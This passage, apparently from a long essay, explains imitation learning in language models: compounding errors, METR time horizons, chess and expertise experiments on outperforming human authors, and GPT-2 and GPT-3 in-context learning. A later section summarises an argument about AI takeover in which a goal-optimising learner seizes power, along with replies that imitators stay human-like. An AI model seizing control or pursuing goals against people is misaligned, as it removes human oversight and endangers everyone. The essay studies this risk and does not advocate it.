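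Ross and Bagnell's argument depends on the learner doing worse after a mistake. LeCun's formula instead assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model can't recover from any error. Miranda points out that the algebra is correct and that the dispute is about three assumptions: that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that recovery is impossible.

LeCun himself calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens are errors and each answer has 500 tokens, so the average answer contains five errors. If the errors are independent, only 0.7 per cent of answers contain none. But if all the errors fall in the tenth of answers that deal with subjects the model hasn't learned, the other 90 per cent contain none. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability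 and Scaling in Language Models*, also finds that generating text token by token reduces reliability, but at a rate that depends on the correlations between tokens.

The assumption of a constant error rate is just as doubtful. Many tokens only finish a word or complete a routine phrase, and a model rarely gets those wrong. An answer fails when the model gets one of a few difficult decisions wrong, such as which method to use in a proof. Explaining the same proof at twice the length doesn't double the number of those decisions.

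Allowing a model to recover from its errors changes the result most. Miranda compares LeCun's formula with a process that can go off track but has some chance of returning at each step. If a model goes off track with probability 0.01 per token and returns with probability 0.1, then in the long run it is on track 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent, of the time, however much it writes. Miranda proposes testing whether LeCun's formula or this process better fits systems that have a program to check their work, but reports no results.

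Whether a model can save an answer by correcting a mistake depends on what counts as correct. A solution that makes an arithmetic slip and fixes it two lines later is usually still a good solution. If such solutions count as correct, ε is only the chance of a mistake that the model fails to repair, which may be far smaller than the chance of a slip. Correction helps little when the mistake has already done harm, such as when an agent has deleted someone's files.

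Even if all three assumptions held, the formula would not show that long answers are impossible. For small ε, a model has an even chance of producing about 0.69/ε tokens without an error, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent. The formula allows ε to keep falling as models and datasets grow, as it has so far. LeCun was right that training can't bring ε to zero, but a model will probably complete a task of any given length without an error if ε is low enough.

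LeCun makes a better argument in the podcast when Lex Fridman asks whether a model might tend towards true answers because they are well represented in the training data. LeCun replies that training covers only a tiny part of all possible prompts. He says fine-tuning can handle perhaps 80 per cent of what people ask, but an unusual prompt can still produce nonsense. This is Ross and Bagnell's concern about situations without examples, and it doesn't need the formula. Whether the concern holds depends on how well a model generalises beyond the text it has seen.

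### Why log loss can remove the penalty for length

Ross and Bagnell's bound multiplies the error rate per step by T², where T is the number of steps. Foster and colleagues asked whether that error rate would stay the same as the demonstrations got longer. A demonstration with 1,000 steps contains ten times as many examples as one with 100 steps, so a learner might become more accurate on each step.

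They proved that this can happen when the learner trains with log loss. Because the log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole demonstration, minimising them fits the distribution of entire sequences, not just the average action. For a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation, the guarantee is:

expected loss of reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

- R is the largest total reward that the task can give.
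- N is the number of policies that the learner is choosing among.
- n is the number of demonstrations.
- δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails.

The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, log(2N/δ) is about 17.5. If success earns a reward of 1, the learner then needs about 14,000 demonstrations to come within 0.01 of the expert's expected reward, whether each demonstration has 100 steps or 10,000.

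The proof avoids the compounding problem by considering the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. A learner that is accurate on the expert's path is therefore also accurate on its own. Counting wrong actions gives a similar guarantee if the learner fits the demonstrations perfectly, but the dependence on length can return if the fit is slightly imperfect. With log loss, the guarantee still holds in that case.

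The conditions matter, and human text satisfies only some of them:

- The policies must share parameters across steps. Language models do this, because the same network predicts every token. If each step had its own parameters, longer tasks would need more demonstrations.
- The total reward must have a fixed limit. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R is T and the loss can grow in proportion to T, though no longer with its square.
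- The set of candidate policies must include the expert's. Nobody knows whether a network can exactly represent the process that produced the web. When it can't, the effect of length depends on the type of mismatch.
- The expert should be deterministic. People continue the same text in many ways, and for such experts halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations. If every step also earns reward, the number needed can grow with the square of the length.

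Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method of querying the expert, including DAgger, can improve on log-loss behaviour cloning for every set of policies, although querying can help a great deal in particular cases.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with their theory. They varied the number of steps from 50 to 500 for a simulated walking figure and for the Atari game Beamrider, and kept the maximum reward the same. Longer tasks made little difference to the walker's results and slightly improved those in Beamrider. But in the test closest to language, where a small GPT-2-style model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, imitators did worse on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complicated policy. As evidence, they use the size of the expert network's weights, an indirect measure of the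 policy's complexity.

This work undermines the claim that imitation must fail on long tasks. It doesn't prove that a language model will succeed, because log N is so large for a network with billions of weights that the guarantee may have little practical value.

### Human text shows how people recover

Text on the web also contains many mistakes and attempts to correct them, while the kart demonstrations had few because Ross was a good driver and rarely got near the edge of the track. Forum threads start with broken code and end with a fix, teachers explain where a student's calculation failed, and writers withdraw a claim they made a paragraph earlier. A model trained on this text sees many examples of the kind that DAgger had to collect deliberately.

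The corrections in human writing are of human mistakes, and a model may make different ones. Finished books and articles also tend to omit the corrections their authors made in drafts. But a model can still write coherently in an unfamiliar situation. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepts that long outputs move away from the training distribution but denies that they must become incoherent or false. Almost any long text is improbable simply because it contains so many words.

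Early language models did sometimes behave like Ross's kart. In April 2023, two new programs, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, attracted wide attention online. They prompted GPT-4 repeatedly so that it would carry out long projects. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks but would sometimes make a small mistake early, fail to correct it and become more and more confused. By the end of the year, most people had given up on both programs. Understanding AI gives the same explanation for a conversation of more than two hours in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting chats to five rounds.

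### Language models on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested execution separately from knowledge and planning. It gave models the plan and all the information they needed for a long synthetic task, so they only had to carry out many simple steps correctly. Larger models completed far more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. LeCun's formula would predict this if ε falls with scale, since a very small improvement on each step makes a large difference over hundreds of steps.

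But the error rate per step rose as the task went on, and the length of the context explained only part of the increase. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the context already contained their own mistakes. This was true of larger models too. The effect resembles the compounding that Ross and Bagnell described, and imitation may contribute to it, because human writing that has contained many errors so far is likely to contain more. Letting models reason in text before answering reduced the effect.

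The best evidence that language models can now do long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later found that a modelling choice had inflated the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, but even with that reduction the increase is more than seventyfold. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

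Autoregressive models, which generate text token by token, now finish work that takes people hours, although GPT-4's failures had seemed to support the claim that errors would stop such models from doing long tasks. The models complete these tasks only half the time, which is far from dependable, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

Imitation alone doesn't explain the METR results, because the recent models also had extensive RL, including RLVR. Like DAgger, RL exposes the model to situations that its own mistakes create, but it supplies a reward instead of the right action. Understanding AI argues that RL was essential to OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that could reason for thousands of tokens, because imitation alone would have led to compounding errors. The METR results are evidence against LeCun's claim about autoregressive models, but they don't show how well a model trained only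 by imitation could have done.

### Why the problem is worse for robots

Compounding errors remain a serious problem when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force a robot applies at a joint. A robot almost never applies exactly the same force as the expert, so it is slightly off the expert's path from the first step, whereas a language model can choose the same token as the expert and stay on the same path.

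Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, even in systems where small disturbances die away exponentially fast, an imitator's error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This holds when the expert and the imitator are both smooth and deterministic. If an error doubled at every step, for example, a deviation of one millimetre would exceed a metre after ten steps. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including RL on a fixed dataset, so training on rewards instead of imitation doesn't avoid the problem if the robot can't practise.

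An imitator can avoid this result if its actions depend on more than the current situation, change abruptly between similar situations, or include randomness that varies greatly with the situation. Expert data that covers a wide enough range of situations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues use these exceptions to explain two popular techniques in robotics, action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. The problem also doesn't appear in every continuous task. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments did about as well over 500 steps as over 50.

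## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it copies

Even a perfect imitator would seemingly do only as well as the people it copies. Silver and colleagues wrote in "Reward is enough" that an imitator may be limited to behaviour that people already exhibit. This objection applies even if errors don't accumulate. If it is right, a model that imitated human writing perfectly would have human limits, and more data and computation would only bring a model closer to them.

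### The ceiling in log loss

Let p be the true distribution of human text, which gives the probability that people write each possible text x, and let π be the model. The model's average log loss on human text has two parts:

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

- H(p) is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable it would be even to someone who knew p exactly.
- KL(p ‖ π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all texts of p(x) × log(p(x)/π(x)). It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

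Training can't change H(p). The divergence is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so log loss is lowest when the model writes exactly as people do, including their mistakes.

Suppose 70 per cent of the texts that add up the primes below 20 give the correct answer, 77, and 30 per cent give 78. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average log loss of 0.61. A more accurate model that gives 77 a probability of 0.99 and 78 a probability of 0.01 has a higher loss, 1.39. Training would therefore push the more accurate model towards giving the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time.

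The claim that imitation can't pass human level might mean that a model can do no better than the average author, the best author, or all the authors combined. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the first two limits, assuming that every author is equally likely to answer any given question and that the model fits the data perfectly. The model's distribution is then the average of the authors' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs. If three authors are right 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 60 per cent of the time.

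The proof holds only if the model picks its answers at random from the distribution it has learned, but developers often make it favour the most likely answers. The proof also requires each author to be equally likely to answer a given question, but real authors write mostly about certain subjects. Finally, it requires the model to fit human text perfectly, which might take more than human ability.

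### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that an imitator would outperform the people it copies. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can write an entry by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. But a model reads 8,633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict that 89 comes next. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, and for large enough primes no known method can do it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

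Many ordinary texts have the same asymmetry. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. A journalist reports what happened yesterday, and the model has to predict it even though perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. Authors may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

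The model has to predict human errors too. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make, and who makes them when she plays the part without necessarily being prone to them herself. In the example of the primes, a model that 30 per cent of the time writes "78" may well be able to work out that the answer is 77.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compares people and models directly at predicting text. Sixty people guessed the next token in passages from the web, one token after another. They made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29 per cent of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same dataset. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about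 five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

The gap was much smaller for tokens that were whole words, so some of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with word fragments. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have an advantage because they store more general knowledge than people, and that they could still be poor at planning. The 125-million-parameter model was also a worse writer than the people it beat, so superhuman prediction does not guarantee good writing.

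A commenter on Yudkowsky's post rightly objected that his argument is about the training task, while his title is about what the trained models are. A training objective can reward improvements that the network never achieves, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't factor products of large primes. A network might also lower its loss by getting better at predicting spelling mistakes, which isn't useful. His argument does refute the idea that log loss stops rewarding ability once a model reaches human level, but it doesn't establish how much of that ability a network learns or whether it shows up in the answers the model writes.

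### Removing scattered mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it copies without any unusual ability, by leaving out their mistakes. Suppose chess players in a certain position choose the best move 60 per cent of the time and each of eight other moves 5 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities will also choose the best move 60 per cent of the time if it samples from them, but it will choose the best move every time if it always takes the likeliest one.

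Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and at temperatures near 0 the program picks the most likely option almost every time. Changing the temperature does not change the network's weights.

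Lowering the temperature amounts to holding a vote among the authors, and votes go wrong when voters share a misconception. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of players choose the same bad move, 30 per cent choose the best one, and the rest split evenly between two others. The model's chance of playing the best move is then:

| Temperature | Errors scattered over eight moves | Most players share one error |
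|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 20% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on real games. They collected about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of the game. It received no rules, no view of the board and no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

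The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of about 1,450 for the model trained on the weakest players. At that rating, it would be 450 points above the best player in its training data and, by the usual Elo formula, would be expected to score about 93 per cent against that player. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as expected from the proof.

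The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each move in 100 games. Compared with sampling at a temperature of 1, the low temperature raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Voting should have this effect if weak players usually make reasonable moves and occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player. A player with a 5 per cent chance of blundering on each move will blunder at least once in 87 per cent of 40-move games.

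The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data wasn't varied enough. In positions that had come up more than 100 times, they found that players' choices became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. Presumably the stronger players' remaining errors come from things that most of them don't understand, so a majority vote wouldn't correct them.

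The network may also have been too small to play much better than 1,500 from the written moves alone, whatever games it learned from. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained another 50-million-parameter model on Lichess games with an average rating of 1,690, and describes its ability as below that level. Testing larger networks on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

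Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved the scores of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. They caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Their chess models show that an imitator can outperform the best author in its data, but only for authors who make many scattered mistakes.

### Many authors with different expertise

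Language models also outperform individual people by covering more subjects. Few experts in international law can also explain cryptography, but a chatbot can explain both. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows why a model can outperform individuals this way even when non-experts share the same misconceptions, as they often do.

A lawyer might be right 90 per cent of the time about law and 30 per cent about cryptography, and a cryptographer the reverse. Each would score 60 per cent on a test split equally between the two fields. If each writes half the text on both subjects, a model that samples from what it has learned also scores 60 per cent. But if each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, the model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent of the time in both. It outscores both people without any change in sampling temperature, because most of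 the text in each field comes from the expert in that field.

Abreu and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for a model to beat two authors, a and b, when it samples in this way:

average over questions x of (reward of a − reward of b) × (share of a − share of b) > 0

Here "share" means the fraction of the text about x that each author wrote. The condition holds if, on the whole, authors who know more about a question also write more about it.

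To test the idea, Abreu and colleagues invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so that none could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and created simulated experts who each knew 10 per cent of the facts, or in another version only 1 per cent. They then trained a GPT-2 model on short paragraphs written by these experts. When there were enough experts and they wrote only about their own areas, the model answered almost every question correctly. Its accuracy fell as experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

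In a separate test, the experts had no specialities and their errors were independent. Each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts, and a model trained on 100 of them got over 80 per cent right when it gave its most likely answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, and the other 80 gave such varied wrong answers that the right one was still the most common.

People on the web don't keep to their own subjects as strictly as the simulated experts did. Many people write about popular topics such as diet while knowing little about them, and a model may learn their misconceptions. The condition probably holds much better in technical subjects that few outsiders discuss.

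The claim that an imitator can do no better than all its authors combined is harder to test. Abreu and colleagues tried questions that no single expert could answer because each required facts from two experts. For example, one expert might know where a fictional inventor was born, and another which river runs through that town. A model with a billion parameters had learned almost all the single facts, but it answered only 34 per cent of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple statistical shortcuts. Rewording the paragraphs about single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose to more than 60 per cent.

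A model that answers such questions does better than someone who could put each question to every expert separately, but no better than the experts could by talking to one another. If "combined" means everything the experts could work out together, this experiment gives no reason to think an imitator can exceed it. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't capture the discovery of new skills.

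### Writing like the best authors

Even a model that exactly matches the distribution of human text can write far better than the average author if the text so far suggests that the author is good. The next move in a record of a grandmaster's game is likely to be strong, and the next line of a carefully argued proof is likely to be correct. To predict both strong and weak authors well, a model therefore needs to estimate how skilled the current author is.

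Karvonen found such an estimate inside his chess model. He fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal activity. The classifier distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with only 69.3 per cent when he used the same method on a network with random weights. Nobody had given the model the players' ratings, so it must have learned to estimate skill from the moves.

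Karvonen then raised the model's estimate of the players' skill. He averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against the lowest level of Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Subtracting the difference instead lowered the win rate to 5.9 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the random moves resembled weak play and that the model continued the game as weak players would.

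The intervention therefore brought out ability that the model already had but wasn't using. In games from the normal starting position, it raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, so it didn't make the model much stronger than it already was at its best.

Prompts and supervised fine-tuning can do something similar for language models. A prompt that resembles careful expert writing makes careful expert answers more likely, and fine-tuning on good answers makes them the model's default. The claim that an imitator can do no better than the average author is the weakest version of the argument for a ceiling, because a model can beat the average by imitating a better author.

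### What better prediction can't supply

These methods work when the right answer is already likely, or when a suitable prompt can make it likely. They don't help with an answer that nobody has written. Suppose a model worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease from the papers in its training data. Given the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", it would probably still say that no cure exists, because that is what people write. A more accurate model of human text would be even more likely to say this.

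A cleverer prompt may not solve the problem. On today's web, text that claims to come from a medical textbook of 2060 is most likely fiction, so a good predictor should continue it with an invented cure. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions changes whose answers it predicts, but the people who wrote the examples didn't know a real cure either. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects that predicting human text will by itself produce abilities far beyond human ones. It is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because a model may need great ability to predict people and still use that ability to write what they would have written.

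An imitator can also fall well short of its source while appearing to match it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the raters often missed the mistakes.

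Gudibande and colleagues mainly blame the weaker base models. ChatGPT had gained far more knowledge and ability from the web than the open models, and fine-tuning, which used about a thousandth as much text as pretraining, couldn't make up the difference. Adding more of ChatGPT's answers improved the scores little or not at all, whereas starting from a larger base model steadily raised them. Copying a single skill worked much better. When they trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's.

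The study is an early one, and developers have since trained models on answers from stronger models at a much larger scale, as in Tülu 3. Its results are still a useful warning that a model that imitates experts convincingly may lack their knowledge. They don't show that an imitator can't outperform its source, since the copies never came close to matching theirs on most tests.

### Copying a superhuman teacher

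Imitation can produce superhuman play if the examples are superhuman. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess but ignored how well the players had done. Instead, they used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. It played by rating every legal move and choosing the one it rated highest, without searching through possible continuations.

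This model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The positions came from ordinary players, so it far surpassed the people whose games it had studied. But its knowledge of which moves were good came from Stockfish, and it remained weaker than Stockfish:

| Player | Rating against other programs on Lichess | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
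| The 270-million-parameter model | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,713 | 99.8% |

Ruoss and colleagues offer several reasons why the model's rating was so much lower against programs. People and programs on Lichess mostly play in separate groups, so their ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign hopeless games, while programs play on and may punish an occasional tactical slip. The researchers also helped the model by letting Stockfish check its five best moves and choose one when all five looked almost certain to win, because the model sometimes switched between winning plans.

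The training was broader than behaviour cloning because the model learned the value of bad moves as well as good ones. A smaller network solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles when trained only to copy Stockfish's chosen moves, and 83.3 per cent when trained on the value of every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues think most of this difference came from the much larger number of examples, because each position has about 30 legal moves but only one chosen move.

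Ruoss and colleagues say that their method needs a strong teacher, in this case Stockfish, and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher. This is the ceiling argument applied to a chess engine instead of human authors, and it shows that the limit comes from the source of the examples, whether or not that source is human. AlphaGo Zero escaped the limit by using search to create a stronger teacher after each round of training, but a model trained only on a fixed collection of human text has no such teacher.

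### A safety argument based on the ceiling

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a good imitator stays human-like, so advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter's central argument is that a system that took control of humanity and allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would let everyone die if they did. Since better training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from people, it should also make such behaviour less likely. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite needs an especially careful argument, and they reply to six attempts at one.

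One of the six arguments, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", so a learner biased towards simple explanations might adopt it. The learner might then seize power to make sure it reaches the goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very determined people don't behave like this. A model that explained most of the data as human behaviour and a few situations as perfect optimisation would also be more complicated than one that treated all of it as human.

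Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree that it needs some such ability, but only for the limited and rather lazy planning that people do. Even if the network works out a plan internally, the plan affects the world only if the system outputs the plan's actions, and an imitator outputs what a person would do.

Cohen and Hutter's argument is compatible with the chess results, because a model that plays like a careful 1,500-rated player instead of a careless 1,000-rated one still behaves like a person. The main objection is that their argument covers few of the systems people now use. Developers train current language models further with RL, which rewards success whether or not a person would have acted the same way. Cohen and Hutter consider RL agents and similar long-term planners far more dangerous, because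 developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They exclude such systems from their conclusion, so their reassurance about a base model doesn't automatically extend to the same model after RL.

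## What language models learned from next-token prediction alone

A base model has had no RL, so its abilities show what a network can learn from text without rewards. ChatGPT and similar products are weaker evidence because they were also trained with RL. By 2020, a base model could read a few examples in its prompt and then attempt a task that nobody had trained it for.

### One objective, many tasks

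To predict the next word in each of these texts, a network needs a different ability:

| Text so far | Next word | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the old cabinet | are | Grammar: the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet" |
| The chemical symbol for gold is | Au | A fact |
| She bought three books at 12 dollars each and paid | 36 | Arithmetic |
| Tom left his chocolate in the drawer. While he was out, Mary moved it to the fridge. Tom came back and looked for it in the | drawer | What Tom believes, which is no longer true |
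| In Python, print(len("banana") * 2) displays | 12 | The output of a program |

Log loss rewards all five abilities in the same way. In the third text, a model that has learned only that a number comes next might give "36" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61. A model that can multiply might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Nobody has to label the sentence as an arithmetic problem or write a reward for it.

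In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a model could learn many tasks by predicting text. A system with one task has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same article might need a summary or a translation. The task, input and output can all be written as a single sequence of tokens. Ordinary supervised training scores only the output, while next-token prediction scores every token, including the output. A model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would therefore also do the task as well as possible. Training may not get a model that far, however, and in early experiments the researchers found that models learned tasks much more slowly this way than with explicit supervision.

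Web pages contain far more tasks than researchers had assembled for multitask training, and nobody has to set them up. According to Radford and colleagues, the two most ambitious multitask projects in language processing had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. The researchers found examples of translation in English web pages, such as a remark by someone who hates the word "perfume" and finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. A language model also gets a training signal from every token, whereas agents on OpenAI's Universe platform had rarely earned a reward to learn from.

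### From a sentiment unit to GPT-2

Product reviews provided an early sign that prediction could teach a network something more abstract than spelling. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character. A recurrent network processes text in order and keeps a running summary of it, in this case 4,096 numbers. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

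The researchers found that one of those numbers tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Using a simple cut-off on that number alone, they classified film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent using all 4,096. When they held the number at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively. The network had no sentiment labels in training, and presumably learned to track sentiment because it helps predict which words a customer will use next.

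The network did much worse on text unlike the product reviews it was trained on. It performed poorly on a test of whether two descriptions of images or videos had related meanings, and it only roughly matched standard methods on reviews of businesses.

OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, used a transformer instead of a recurrent network. The transformer, a design from Google, lets each position in a text draw directly on the earlier ones. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, or weights. Pretraining gave it a good general starting point, but OpenAI still had to fine-tune it on labelled examples for each task. After fine-tuning, it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, including results from networks designed for a particular task.

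With GPT-2, Radford and colleagues left out that second step. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer on about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that had received some upvotes, then tested it without changing its weights. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after a news article, because people online often write this before a summary. To get a translation, they wrote several English sentences with their French equivalents, followed by an English sentence without one.

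The results were uneven. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on over 127,000 examples at answering questions about a passage. Its summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article, although removing the prompt "TL;DR:" made them clearly worse. It translated French into English badly, but the researchers were surprised that it could do so at all, since they had tried to remove non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. It correctly answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions, while the smallest model in the study got no more than 1 per cent. GPT-2 was too weak for practical use on most of these tasks, but performance improved with model size on several of them.

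### Learning a task from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether this improvement would continue. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens. They gave it each task in up to three ways: with an instruction only, with one example, or with as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token prompt, usually between 10 and 100. They did not update its weights during these tests.

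| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Strong earlier model that looked nothing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |

On three question sets, GPT-3 was compared with an earlier model that had trained on the task itself. GPT-3 surpassed it on one set and came close on another. Brown and colleagues also had GPT-3 unscramble words, add three-digit numbers and use an invented word after reading its definition once. It did badly on some tests of logical relations between sentences and of reading comprehension.

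In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, follows from the same objective. Suppose a text reads "4 → 8, 5 → 10, 7 →". After the first pair, doubling and adding four are both possible rules. A model that considers them equally likely gives "10" a probability of 0.5 in the second pair, for a loss of about 0.69. After "10", only doubling fits, so the model can give "14" a high probability. A model that ignored the earlier pairs would keep incurring a loss of about 0.69 on each new pair. The web is full of price lists, glossaries, verb tables and exam papers in which the first few lines reveal the rule for the rest, so training favours a network that can infer a rule from the preceding text.

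This answered the objection that an imitator can learn only the fixed set of skills in its training examples. The policy π(a | s) is fixed once training ends, but the situation s includes the whole prompt, so the model can carry out a procedure that first appears there without any change to its weights. GPT-3 therefore had some of the adaptability that Silver and colleagues wanted from RL agents, though only while the examples stayed in its prompt.

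It is less clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues say that a model may be learning a new task or only recognising one from its training, and they use the same term for both. The LAMBADA results look mostly like recognition. The task is to supply the final word of a sentence, but without examples nothing in the prompt indicates that the sentence must end there, so a language model may choose a word that continues it. Several examples make the format clear, though a single one lowered the score, but they don't teach the model to understand the passage. GPT-3's results on removing random symbols from the middle of words are better evidence of learning, because that task is unlikely to be common on the web and GPT-3 got better at it as the number of examples grew.

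In-context learning can also arise without imitation. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, the independent AI writer Gwern Branwen quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose group had found that agents with memory also learned how to learn when trained by RL on a series of related tasks. Someone had to provide those tasks, whereas ordinary web pages had supplied them for GPT-3. With about twice the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go specialist, OpenAI produced a model that could attempt almost any task in writing. The essay compares GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days (each a day's work at a million billion operations per second) with OpenAI's estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero.

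### How loss falls with size and data

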